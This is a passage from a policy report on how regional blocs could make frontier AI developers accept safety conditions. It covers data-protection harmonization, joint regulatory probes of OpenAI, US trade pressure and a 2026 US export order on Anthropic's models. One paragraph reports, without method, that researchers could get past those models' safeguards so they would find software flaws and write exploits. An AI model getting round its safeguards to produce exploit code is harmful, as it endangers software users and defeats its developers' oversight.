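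The three governments could act under DEFA or write the same requirement into their national rules. They would need to agree on a test, accept one another's results and promise not to settle separately with a developer. They could then act without an ASEAN decision, as they did in January 2026. All three already have legal powers over online services, so they could probably put a narrow condition in place, such as one on sexual deepfakes or fraud, within a year or two. A condition that required regulators to judge dangerous capabilities would take longer, because they would first need evaluators or an arrangement to rely on Europe's.

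COMESA and the Andean Community have better legal tools but much smaller markets. On the middle estimate, OpenAI would earn between $200 million and $300 million a year from each. That is enough to make a $40 million test worthwhile, but it leaves little margin if the real figure is half that. The two blocs could more easily require a developer to submit documents it has already written for the EU, and use their existing powers to punish false ones.

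In Mercosur, Brazil would lose little leverage by going ahead without Argentina. If Brazil passes its AI bill, Uruguay and Paraguay could recognize Brazilian test results. The Pacific Alliance seems the least likely to act as a whole. Chile, Colombia and Peru could coordinate without Mexico, but they would give up most of the bloc's market.

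## What attempts to harmonize data protection achieved

Data-protection laws govern how companies and public bodies collect, use and share information about people. Governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America have been trying to make these laws more alike for up to twenty years, longer than they have worked together on AI. They have also dealt with many of the same companies, since large American technology firms hold much of the world's personal data. Their results are a good guide to what regional AI rules might achieve.

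### The Malabo Convention

The African Union is the only one of the four blocs with a treaty that sets out full data-protection rules. Its Assembly adopted the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in June 2014. The convention needed 15 ratifications to take effect. Mauritania became the fifteenth country to ratify it in May 2023, and it took effect on June 8, nine years after its adoption and twelve years after officials drafted it, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force*.

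A July 2024 status list from the African Union (2024) shows that 16 of its 55 members had ratified the convention, 13 had signed without ratifying, and 26 had done neither. South Africa and Nigeria had only signed, and Egypt, Algeria, Morocco, Kenya and Ethiopia had not signed. The convention therefore bound none of the five countries that produce half of the African Union's output, and the 16 countries it did bind produce less than a fifth.

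Most of the large economies had their own data-protection laws and little need for another. Kenya's Cabinet approved the Malabo Convention in 2025, but the National Assembly had not approved it by September 2026. *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* (Naliaka, 2026) reports on a policy brief that attributes the delay partly to a common belief that Kenya's existing laws are more modern. The drafting process also hindered ratification. According to EU Cyber Direct, some members joined only in the later stages, and the convention combined electronic commerce, data protection and cybersecurity, which many countries handle in separate laws.

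The text the African Union (2014) adopted requires each government to pass a data-protection law and set up an independent authority to enforce it. Companies must declare most data processing to that authority and get its permission to process genetic or biometric data. A company with no office in a member state must name a representative. The authority can fine companies and, in an emergency, order them to stop processing.

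All of these powers belong to national authorities. The African Union monitors progress and advises governments, but it cannot investigate or punish a company. The convention also prohibits companies from sending personal data outside the African Union unless the destination protects it adequately or a national authority approves the transfer. This comes close to a pooled access condition, but the convention names no common body to judge which countries protect data adequately, so national authorities can reach different answers.

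For most companies, little changed when the treaty took effect. Companies in Senegal and Ghana still answer to their national regulators under laws from 2008 and 2012, respectively, which predate the treaty. Orji (2018), in *The African Union Convention on Cybersecurity*, had already named slow ratification and the lack of effective regional coordination as major reasons governments were not applying the treaty.

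The African Union has since relied more on guidance. In October 2026 its members validated a health data framework to guide countries in writing their own laws, according to allAfrica's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026).

### ASEAN's framework and model clauses

ASEAN's ministers adopted a Framework on Personal Data Protection in November 2016. It lists principles on matters such as consent, accuracy, security and transfers abroad, but states that it creates no obligations under domestic or international law. A government could therefore endorse it without having a data-protection law or planning to pass one.

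Several members passed laws afterward, including Thailand in 2019, Indonesia in 2022 and Vietnam in 2025. The laws share many principles but differ in ways that matter to companies. Vietnam, for example, requires companies that send personal data abroad to file an assessment with the Ministry of Public Security, while Singapore mostly leaves companies to make sure the recipient protects the data.

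In January 2021 ASEAN approved a more practical tool, a set of model contract clauses for companies that send personal data to each other across borders. The clauses are voluntary, and ASEAN only encourages governments to promote them (Mayer Brown, 2021). Members did not have to change their regulations, according to the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

The ASEAN model clauses are useful where national law gives them legal effect. A company that uses them in Singapore satisfies Singapore's rule on transferring data abroad, as Global Compliance News' *Adopting the ASEAN Model Contractual Clauses for cross border data transfers* (2021) explains. In a country that doesn't restrict transfers, a company gains much less from signing the clauses.

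There seems to be no public count of the companies that use the clauses, but indirect evidence suggests that uptake is modest. Almost five years after ASEAN approved the clauses, the Singapore FinTech Association's *Data Without Borders* (2025) still called for more promotion and use of them. Most businesses in its survey wanted a regional framework with consistent rules. Low uptake would not be unusual for this kind of tool. In a 2024 British survey, only 14% to 35% of businesses that shared personal data internationally said they used standard contractual clauses, according to the UK government's *Phase 2 Evaluation of the implementation of IDTAs*.

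Even wide use of the clauses would not give ASEAN leverage over foreign companies. The clauses make it easier to move data, which companies already want to do, and ASEAN takes nothing away from companies that ignore them.

### Latin America's shared standards

Latin American countries cooperate on data protection mainly through the Ibero-American Data Protection Network (RIPD, its Spanish initials). The Spanish data-protection agency and delegations from 14 countries founded it in Guatemala in 2003. The network brings together national regulators, including those of Spain and Portugal, and has no formal tie to Mercosur or the Pacific Alliance.

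The Ibero-American Data Protection Network issued guidelines for harmonizing national laws in 2007 and a fuller set of standards in 2017. The standards describe the rights, duties and regulatory powers that a national law should contain. In 2016, the heads of government of the Ibero-American countries had asked for a proposal on data-protection cooperation, but the standards are non-binding guidance for legislators.

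In May 2026, RIPD updated its *Estándares de Protección de Datos de los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2026), adding references to the traceability, human oversight and regular auditing of AI systems. In the preamble, RIPD acknowledges that national laws are still not harmonized and that some countries have no data-protection law. It also describes the EU's rules as an obligatory reference for the region's legislators.

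Mexico shows how little the standards restrain a government. Its independent data-protection authority drafted the 2017 standards, which call for every country to have such an authority. In 2025 Mexico abolished that authority and gave its work to a government ministry.

Mercosur has no common data-protection law. Argentina passed its law in 2000, Uruguay in 2008 and Brazil in 2018, and each then dealt separately with the European Union over an adequacy decision, which is a finding by the European Commission that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Companies can then send data there from Europe without special contracts or other safeguards.

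Argentina obtained its EU adequacy decision in 2003 and Uruguay in 2012, and the Commission confirmed both in January 2024. Brazil's followed on January 26, 2026. Brazil recognized the EU's data protection at the same time (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*). The Commission will review Brazil's decision after four years.

Europe and Brazil announced their decisions together, but the law firm Kennedys points out that the decisions are legally independent. Neither decision covers data that moves between Brazil and the rest of Mercosur. Three Mercosur members reached similar terms with Europe over 23 years without negotiating as a group, although the bloc requires them to negotiate tariffs together.

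### Sixteen regulators and ChatGPT

RIPD's action on ChatGPT is the closest precedent for a joint regional investigation of a frontier developer. On May 8, 2023, the network announced that its 16 data-protection authorities would supervise the service and coordinate their actions for the first time.

According to DataGuidance's *International* (2023), the authorities were concerned about the legal basis for OpenAI's use of personal data, the information it gave to users, and users' ability to exercise their rights. They also suspected that OpenAI might be passing data to others without consent, that it did too little to keep children off the service, and that its security was inadequate. They advised people to read the privacy policy before giving ChatGPT any personal data.

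A week later, Colombia's regulator, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio, opened its own investigation into whether OpenAI complied with the country's 2012 data-protection law. *Superindustria le pone la lupa a la aplicación “Chat-GPT”* (2023) presented the case as part of the network's joint work. But the network had no investigators or legal powers of its own, so each authority had to proceed under its national law.

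Later in 2023, the network's secretariat still described the action as under way. No joint finding, order or fine has become public since. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Ibero-American Network coordinated action in investigation into ChatGPT data processing practices* lists no step after the announcement. OpenAI announced no concession to the network. Some authorities may have received answers in private, but the joint action seems to have lapsed.

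OpenAI had met similar demands in Italy days earlier, but only after the regulator's order led it to close the service there. RIPD set no public deadline and did not threaten a block. The possible fines were also small. Colombia's law caps a fine at 2,000 monthly minimum wages, or about half a million dollars in 2023.

Joint investigations can produce results even without a bloc. Four Canadian authorities, one federal and three provincial, also began investigating OpenAI in 2023 and published their joint findings in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *PIPEDA Findings #2026-002* (2026). They concluded that OpenAI had collected personal information without adequate consent, according to apd.cat's *Canada closes investigation into OpenAI*. The investigation took three years, and by then OpenAI had replaced the models they started with several times. Still, four regulators in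 one country could agree on a common set of facts more easily than 16 in different countries.

### Why countries copied Europe one by one

Data-protection laws spread widely while the regional projects struggled. Muñoz del Arco reports in *Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos* that 144 countries, about three-quarters of the world's total, had such laws by January 2022. He reproduces a map based partly on surveys by the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf, whose own count reached 172 by early 2025.

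Much of this legislation resembles European law. Latin America's early laws borrowed from Spain's 1999 act, which implemented a 1995 EU directive. Ten countries in the region had data-protection laws by 2016, before the EU's current law, the GDPR, began to apply. More recent laws, such as those of Brazil and Kenya, follow the GDPR.

Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, attributes the spread of GDPR-style laws to the legislatures that copied them, not to companies that chose to follow European rules worldwide. Greenleaf also uses the term Brussels Effect for EU laws that cover foreign companies directly and for international agreements that adopt European standards.

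A legislature had good reasons to copy Europe's law without waiting for its neighbors. It was ready to use, and local lawyers could consult the court decisions and official guidance that came with it. Many foreign companies already complied with it. A government could also act as soon as it had a majority in parliament, whereas Africa's treaty took nine years to enter into force.

The EU also rewarded countries individually. A study cited in ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* found that digital trade rose by up to 14% in countries that obtained an adequacy decision. No regional text offered a comparable benefit. Kenya opened adequacy talks with the EU in 2024, a year before its Cabinet approved the Malabo Convention.

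Copying made national laws more alike than the regional texts did, but it didn't give countries any joint power. Brazil's authority cannot fine a company for what it does in Argentina, and a settlement with one country's authority doesn't bind the company in the other. The EU avoids this problem because its national authorities apply one regulation and have to cooperate on cross-border cases.

### What the GDPR changed outside Europe

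Some companies extended European protections to the rest of the world. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, Microsoft announced that it would offer the law's main rights to its customers everywhere.

Facebook, by contrast, moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from a contract with its Irish company to one with its American parent, which placed them outside the GDPR. Many of these users lived in countries that now belong to the four blocs. Facebook could still offer them similar privacy settings, but they lost the right to enforce European law against it.

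Christian Peukert and colleagues measured the GDPR's effect on more than 110,000 websites in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022). They recorded how often each site connected a visitor's browser to outside companies, such as advertising and analytics services, from a year before the law took effect to six months after. Websites cut these connections substantially, even websites the law did not cover. Google also lost business, but less than its rivals, so its market share grew.

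This is good evidence that a strict law in a large market can change conduct elsewhere. But the researchers measured connections to outside companies, which are only a rough guide to how much privacy people gained.

The GDPR also cost foreign companies money. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente studied companies in 61 countries and found that those exposed to the law through sales to Europe lost about 8% of their profits on average. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much, while the effect on large ones was not statistically significant. A company the size of OpenAI could probably absorb the cost of a similar regional rule, while a local competitor might struggle.

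These results concern Europe's own law and the companies that do business there. They don't measure what happened when Kenya or Brazil passed a similar law, and Europe's market is far larger than either of theirs.

### Whether copied rules burden poorer countries

In January 2026 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank ITIF, published a report broadly attacking the export of European digital rules. ITIF, whose funders include large technology companies, calls this export "regulatory imperialism". The report argues that poorer countries, fearing the loss of access to Europe, adopt rules they had no part in writing and then lack the money and staff to apply them.

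Its evidence on weak regulators is persuasive. Kenya's data-protection authority had barely a quarter of the resources it needed under the government's plan for 2022 to 2025. Egypt passed a law in 2020 but had not set up its authority by 2022. Cape Verde's regulator approved more than 1,300 international data transfers in 2022 and fined no one.

The report also argues that the rules helped foreign suppliers. In Brazil, the number of Western companies selling privacy technology rose from none to 17 in 2021, compared with four domestic ones. But Brazilian businesses may have benefited from the wider choice, and the figures don't show whether local suppliers would have done better without the law.

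Some of the other figures cannot support the argument. ITIF cites estimates that restrictions on data flows reduced gross output by 9.1% in South Africa and 7.8% in Indonesia between 2013 and 2018. But the GDPR applied only from May 2018, South Africa did not begin enforcing its data-protection law until 2021, and Indonesia passed its law in 2022. If the estimates are right, the losses must have come mostly from other restrictions.

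Cape Verde's paperwork is also a poor argument against the GDPR, which lets companies make most transfers under standard contracts without a regulator's prior approval. The Malabo Convention, which Cape Verde has ratified, makes national authorities responsible for authorizing transfers. A regional agreement can therefore be more burdensome than the European law.

Supporters of strong data protection can reply that weak enforcement is a reason to fund regulators properly rather than abandon the rules. Abdoulaye Tall, who chairs the law committee of Senegal's National Assembly, called in September 2026 for Africa's data-protection authorities to have greater means to act, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026). The policy brief on Kenya proposes letting the country's authority keep a share of the fines and registration fees it collects. This would make the authority less dependent on the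 treasury but also give it a financial reason to impose fines.

The benefits of adequacy also weaken the critics' case. The report's complaint that Brazil had adopted GDPR-style rules without receiving an adequacy decision no longer applies, because Brazil obtained one that same month. The complaint remains fair for Kenya and South Africa, which took on the burden of a European-style law but still have no adequacy decision and so lack the easier data transfers it brings.

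The report recommends regional cooperation instead and cites ASEAN's model clauses as a good example. Such voluntary tools are cheaper for businesses, but they would not help a bloc make an unwilling company change its product.

### Which lessons apply to AI

The regional AI texts closely resemble the earlier data-protection texts. ASEAN's AI guides are voluntary, like its 2016 data-protection framework, and the African Union's AI strategy leaves legislation to its members. These texts may give national lawmakers a common vocabulary, but companies will mostly respond to the national laws that follow. A treaty would bind the states that ratified it, but experience with the Malabo Convention suggests that the largest economies might stay out if they already had AI laws they preferred.

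A joint investigation of an AI developer would need more preparation than RIPD's. The members could choose one authority to question the company for the group, set a deadline for its reply, and agree on what each would do if it refused. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines showed with Grok that national regulators can impose a serious penalty within days.

Countries could also copy the EU's duties for general-purpose models individually, as they did with data protection. If Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia all required the safety documents that developers already prepare for Brussels, they would share a requirement without negotiating a treaty. To gain leverage, they would still have to agree to enforce it together. They would also need to refer to the EU's current tests instead of copying a fixed list, because AI tests go out of date much faster than privacy principles.

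Countries have less incentive to copy the EU's rules on AI than its rules on data protection. The AI Act offers nothing like an adequacy decision, so a Brazilian company that sells an AI system in Europe has to comply with the Act whatever Brazil's own law says. The Act's worldwide effect may also be weaker, if Christoph is right that AI developers can limit their compliance to one market more easily than companies could under the GDPR.

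AI rules that apply only to frontier developers should cost local businesses much less than data-protection laws do. A data-protection law covers almost every shop, clinic and school that keeps records about people, whereas a duty to test frontier models would cover perhaps a dozen companies, none of them based in the four blocs. ITIF's warning about small businesses applies more to AI laws that also impose duties on deployers.

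A regional AI regulator could be small because it would have so few companies to supervise, but its staff would need rarer skills than data-protection officials do. Those officials can learn a good deal from a company's privacy policy and records, whereas an AI evaluator has to design tests for abilities that the developer may not have noticed. Several of Africa's data-protection authorities already lack the money to enforce data protection, which is the easier job, so sharing AI evaluators would probably help them more than another common legal text.

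## How home governments can weaken a bloc's threat

When a bloc sets a condition for access to its market, a developer's home government may side with the developer. The US or Chinese government can threaten the bloc's members with tariffs until they drop the condition. It can also restrict who may use a model, which can cut the bloc off regardless of what the bloc decides about market access. The United States took both kinds of action in 2026, although no bloc had yet imposed such a condition on AI.

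### What Malaysia and Cambodia promised

On October 26, 2025, the United States signed separate Agreements on Reciprocal Trade with two ASEAN members, Malaysia and Cambodia. Malaysia and Cambodia each accepted a long list of commitments in return for a set US tariff rate, which was 19% for Malaysia. WTI's *Malaysia* and WTI's *Cambodia*, in the World Trade Institute's treaty database, give the full texts.

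The table covers the commitments closest to an AI condition. A *digital services tax* applies to the revenue that large online companies earn from users in a country.

| Subject | Malaysia | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services taxes | None that discriminate against US companies | Same |
| Other digital rules | None that discriminate against US digital services; a footnote confirms Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest | Same ban, no footnote |
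| Technology and source code | May not require US companies to hand them over as a condition of doing business | Same |
| Main exceptions to that ban | Specific investigations by regulators and courts; government purchases; critical infrastructure; financial stability | Specific investigations by regulators and courts |
| New digital trade agreements | Must consult Washington before making one that jeopardizes essential US interests | Same |
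| US export controls | Must align with all of them | Must align with relevant ones when Washington asks |
| US restrictions on other countries' goods and services | Must adopt measures of equivalent effect, or agree on a timetable | Must adopt similar measures that respect its own sovereign interests |

### Would a safety test breach the agreements?

None of these clauses mentions AI. A safety test that applied to every frontier model provider, American or Chinese, would probably comply with both agreements. It would not be a tax, and it would not favor local companies, since neither country has a frontier developer.

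Washington could still argue that the test discriminated in practice. If the duty began at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, most of the companies above that threshold would be American. The bloc could answer that Chinese developers had to pass the same test, but this would be less convincing if people could download Chinese models that no regulator had checked. Applying the test to local companies that host open-weight models would therefore help the bloc's legal case as well as its users.

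How the regulator tests a model also matters. An evaluator who works through an API doesn't need source code, but the agreements also prohibit making companies "provide access to a particular technology" or to other proprietary knowledge. A developer might argue that this covers early access to an unreleased model. That argument is weak against a test of what the model does, because the clause seems aimed at governments that make foreign companies share know-how with local ones. The argument would be stronger if the regulator demanded the model's weights.

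The exception for regulators would not fully solve this problem. It covers source code, and algorithms expressed in source code, when a regulator or court needs them for a specific investigation, inspection or examination. Model weights are long lists of numbers, so they may not count as source code. A test required of every new model also seems less likely to qualify as a specific examination than an inquiry into one suspicious model.

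Malaysia has more freedom to regulate than Cambodia. Its exceptions would let it set conditions on the models its ministries buy, and its financial regulators could probably require tests of the models banks use. Cambodia has neither exception, so a common rule written to suit Cambodia would have to be narrower than one Malaysia could adopt alone.

Both countries also agreed to admit American goods without further checks if they meet American or international standards. This could prevent a regional test of the AI inside an American medical device, but it would not affect chatbots or APIs, which are services.

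The duty to consult could apply if ASEAN wrote an AI condition into a digital trade agreement, such as an annex to DEFA. Consultation would not give Washington a veto, but Washington would learn of the plan before it was final and could start persuading the more hesitant members to oppose it.

The legal arguments may matter less than who decides them, because neither agreement sets up a tribunal. If the United States believes that Malaysia has broken a promise, it can act under American law, after consulting Malaysia if practicable. It can also end either agreement on about six months' notice. The Malaysian text allows additional tariffs for reasons such as national security or unfair trade practices, so Malaysia could face new tariffs even if it kept every promise.

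### Where the agreements stood in late 2026

The agreements lost much of their legal basis on February 20, 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law used to impose the original tariffs did not allow tariffs of that kind. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* reports that Malaysia had never ratified its agreement, which had provoked a domestic backlash, and that even the trade minister at the time had admitted it was lopsided. His successor, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement null and void in March, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Johari confirms Malaysia-US trade deal nullified* (2026). Cambodia said it would go ahead with ratification, according to Wester and Snedden of the Asia Society.

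The US government brought the tariffs back under another law, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it tax imports from a country whose trade practices it finds unreasonable. In July it imposed tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on 60 economies over forced labor. Malaysia got the lowest rate, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026). Yusof (2026) explains in *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* that keeping this rate depended on labor reforms Malaysia had promised.

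On November 25 the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) proposed further tariffs on 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity. Six are ASEAN members: Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam (EconoTimes' *USTR Proposes Tariffs on 14 Economies as Markets Slide* (2026)). Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports that Malaysia faces up to 18% more, or 25% if USTR is dissatisfied with the talks or with Malaysia's commitments under the 2025 agreement. Johari replied that the total must not exceed the 19% Malaysia had been promised, and that Malaysia should keep its advantage from signing early. USTR will set the final rates in the first quarter of 2027.

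Both governments were relying on an agreement that one of them had declared void. The digital clauses probably have little legal force in Malaysia, but a government trying to lower its tariff rate will hesitate to pass a rule that contradicts them.

### Brazil's digital rules and American tariffs

By March 2026 the United States had signed eight reciprocal trade agreements, including ones with Indonesia, Argentina, El Salvador and Guatemala, and had framework agreements, which outline later deals, with Ecuador, Thailand and Vietnam (Opportimes, *The 8 Trade Reconciliation Agreements (ART) signed by the United States*, 2026). Ecuador agreed to ban discriminatory digital services taxes, and Argentina's framework gives American exporters preferential access in areas that include digital trade (VATupdate, *Summary of Agreements with Trinidad and Tobago, Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador*). American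 officials are to review how El Salvador and Guatemala are carrying out their agreements within six months of the agreements taking effect (Supply Chain Dive).

Argentina belongs to Mercosur, while El Salvador and Guatemala belong to none of the four blocs. Mercosur requires consensus, so Argentina can veto a condition the other members want. An Argentine government that had promised the United States not to discriminate against American digital services would have one more reason to do so.

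Brazil shows what can happen to a country that regulates American technology companies without such a deal. USTR began investigating it in July 2025 and ruled against it on June 1, 2026, on six subjects, including digital trade, ethanol and deforestation. The digital trade practices that USTR (2026) lists include court orders to remove political content, restrictions on companies' access to their Brazilian assets, and "shutting down a site altogether". These match the 2024 dispute in which Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X and froze Starlink's accounts. Brazil won that dispute, but the measures it used became part of the American case for tariffs.

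USTR also objected to Brazil's support for Pix, the state-run payment system, which competes with American payment companies. It has so far made no finding on Brazil's limits on sending personal data abroad or on a June 2025 Supreme Court decision, according to CM Trade Law's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026). The AI bill before Brazil's Congress is not on the list of practices, but USTR sometimes objects to bills before they pass. Its annual report on trade barriers in March criticized a proposed Brazilian digital competition law, according to The Rio Times (2026).

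A 25% U.S. tariff on some Brazilian goods took effect on July 22. It exempted coffee, beef and certain orange products (Xinhua, *U.S. unveils 25 pct tariffs on certain goods from Brazil*, 2026), probably because American shoppers would have noticed higher prices. Two days later, the 12.5% forced-labor tariff also began to apply to Brazil. Brazil responded by starting procedures under its Reciprocity Law, which allows retaliation, and announcing a case at the World Trade Organization (Xinhua, *Brazil rejects new U.S. tariffs, to take action at WTO*, 2026).

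In November the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative proposed higher duties on Brazilian aircraft and sugar. Its head, Jamieson Greer, said the duties were meant to "help bring Brazil to the table" (Xinhua, *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports*, 2026). Brazil's government replied that the U.S. wanted to make Brazil change its rules on the Pix payment system and digital commerce, among other things, and that it would not yield to threats (Xinhua, *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs*, 2026).

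The case covers six subjects, so nobody can say how much of the tariff is due to digital rules. More than a year of pressure had not made Brazil give in, but a smaller country might have given in much sooner.

### Threats over digital taxes

The longest record of such threats is over digital services taxes, and the results vary. After France adopted a 3% tax in 2019, the United States announced tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods but never collected them, and France kept the tax. In 2021 the United States announced and immediately suspended similar tariffs on Austria, Britain, India, Italy, Spain and Turkey. President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on June 27, 2025, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due.

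The threats have since grown. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that were planning new digital services taxes (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). The next month he announced an investigation of the EU over its fines on American technology companies (CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). A bloc that copies Europe's AI rules could therefore face the same hostility without Europe's capacity to retaliate.

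Canada sells about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, which helps explain why it gave in when France did not. Of the four blocs, the Pacific Alliance is the most exposed by this measure. Its largest member, Mexico, sent more than 80% of its exports to the United States in 2024. The share was nearly 40% for Cambodia and about 30% for Vietnam, but 10% to 13% for Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. African countries together send less than a tenth of their exports to the United States, although some also depend on American aid or trade preferences.

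Even a moderately exposed country has a lot to lose compared with the size of its AI market. The United States imported more than $50 billion of Malaysian goods in 2024, so each percentage point of tariff on all of them would add roughly $500 million a year in duties. OpenAI's yearly revenue from Malaysia is perhaps $110 million, if Malaysia supplies its share of the middle estimate for ASEAN. American importers would pay part of the duty, and exemptions would reduce it, but Washington could still threaten Malaysia with much larger losses than Malaysia could impose on OpenAI.

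### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Washington's control over the models themselves became clear in June 2026. Early that month the president signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on releasing frontier models. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went much further, sending Anthropic a letter that required a license before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The requirement applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

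An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Without those safeguards, a user could ask the models to find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). It also said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

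The order applied to allies and rivals alike. Customers in Tokyo and London lost access to the models, and so did American customers, whom the government had not meant to cut off.

According to Mayer Brown, the government had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had also told companies in three published opinions that using software remotely through the cloud was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's authority.

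Just Security describes the order as a sharp contrast with the administration's previous approach. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would rescind an earlier rule on AI exports, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. A foreign government that had planned around that announcement would have been badly surprised a year later.

Senior Anthropic executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, met Lutnick and other officials over the next two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. On June 26 a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced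 AI models* that the government asked OpenAI during the same period to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The department dropped the license requirement on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

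In 18 days the American government obtained safety commitments from Anthropic, a frontier developer, in return for permission to sell, which is what a bloc would want. It had this leverage because it could stop the company from serving foreigners anywhere, which in practice closed the company's whole market for those models. Anthropic also had a strong reason to settle quickly, because it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing weeks earlier.

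Foreign governments had been asking for access to Mythos even before June. A model that finds hidden flaws in software can help defend a country's banks and power grid, so a government that lacks it may feel less safe than its neighbors. A government asking for access as a favor can hardly threaten to keep the model out.

### China's proposed controls

China may gain similar powers. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or API. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for future releases. The ministry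 said most AI technology would remain free to export.

The proposal is much milder than the American order of June 12. People in Lagos or Jakarta could still use a Chinese chatbot. It would mostly affect governments and companies that want to run the newest Chinese models on local servers, and these customers are also the most worried about being cut off.

### How this changes the bargaining

Tariffs make it more expensive for a bloc to carry out its threat. In the earlier model, members would block a service if *S* ≥ *V* − *H*, where *V* is the value of the service, *H* the harm they expect from it and *S* the value of the best substitute. If the home government may retaliate, the condition becomes

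*S* − *qT* ≥ *V* − *H*

where *T* is what the retaliation would cost the members and *q* is the chance that it happens.

Suppose again that the service is worth $2 billion a year to ten states and the substitute $1.7 billion, and that they expect $500 million of harm from the service. Without retaliation, blocking the service leaves them $200 million better off. A one-in-five chance of tariffs that cost them $1 billion cancels that gain. The home government may never have to impose the tariffs, because the members will drop the condition once they think tariffs are likely enough.

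A government can also aim tariffs at one member and spare the others, which is enough to defeat a group that barely reaches the compliance threshold. It can also do the reverse and give better terms to a country that makes its own promises than to that country's neighbors, as Malaysia's lower forced-labor tariff rate shows.

But Washington may not defend every developer. In February 2026 the US Department of War labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and some observers suspected that the June order singled the company out. A bloc may face little retaliation if its dispute is with a developer on bad terms with its own government. The bloc would also be safer asking for commitments the developer has already made to American officials, since Washington could hardly call the same demand unreasonable.

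A home government that controls the model may withdraw the service for its own reasons, even if the bloc has asked for nothing and the developer wants to stay. If the developer sees a one-in-ten chance of this in a given year, the bloc's market is worth about a tenth less to it. This changes the developer's own calculation little, because the $240 million of profit that ten states put at stake in the earlier example would fall to $216 million, still well above the $140 million cost of the cheaper condition.

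More seriously, the home government can make compliance illegal. Under the June 12 letter, Anthropic would have needed a license to let a Malaysian or Brazilian evaluator use Fable 5, because the evaluator would have been a foreign person. If a bloc required its own staff to test a model while such an order was in force, even a willing developer could not agree. The bloc would have to waive the test, accept results from American evaluators or do without the model.

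The trade agreements could make this worse by limiting the substitutes. If Washington restricted a Chinese AI service to protect American security, Malaysia's agreement would commit it to an equivalent measure or at least a timetable for one. Malaysia would then find it harder to replace an American model with a Chinese one, which would lower *S* and make Malaysia's threat to block the American model less credible.

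The risk of withdrawal can also strengthen a bloc. A hospital that fears losing its AI model overnight has good reason to keep a second supplier ready, and it then loses less if its own government blocks the first. In the report's model, preparing for an American order raises *S* just as preparing for a block would.

### Whether pressure brings states together

Governments under pressure may also cooperate more. The June order gave even close American allies a reason to want suppliers that Washington cannot switch off, including open-weight models. Colombia's president responded to American criticism of Pix by calling for countries across Latin America to adopt it, The Rio Times reports. Mercosur signed its agreement with the EU in January 2026, and ASEAN signed DEFA that November. American tariffs probably made both agreements more attractive, although the negotiations began long before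 Trump returned to office.

Tariff threats also lose force if courts keep striking the tariffs down. American courts cut back the tariff program twice in 2026 (Almazora, 2026, *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*). After the first ruling, Wester and Snedden observed that countries still negotiating with Washington, including Vietnam, Thailand and the Philippines, had less reason to hurry. A bloc might reasonably hold out against a tariff that a court could soon cancel, but its exporters would lose orders in the meantime.

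The evidence from ASEAN is less encouraging for joint action. In April 2025 its economic ministers agreed not to retaliate against the first round of tariffs, but members then sought separate deals. Malaysia's reply to the November 2026 proposal again concerned its own tariff rate.

Countries seem more willing to cooperate when they don't have to confront Washington, as with trade with Europe or a shared payment system. An AI condition would be harder to agree on, because members would risk their exports to the United States for a safety benefit they might not notice for years. Brazil has shown that a large country with other customers can hold out. Cambodia and Mexico, which depend much more on American buyers, are likely to be the first to ask their partners to drop the condition.

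## Other ways for small states to gain bargaining power

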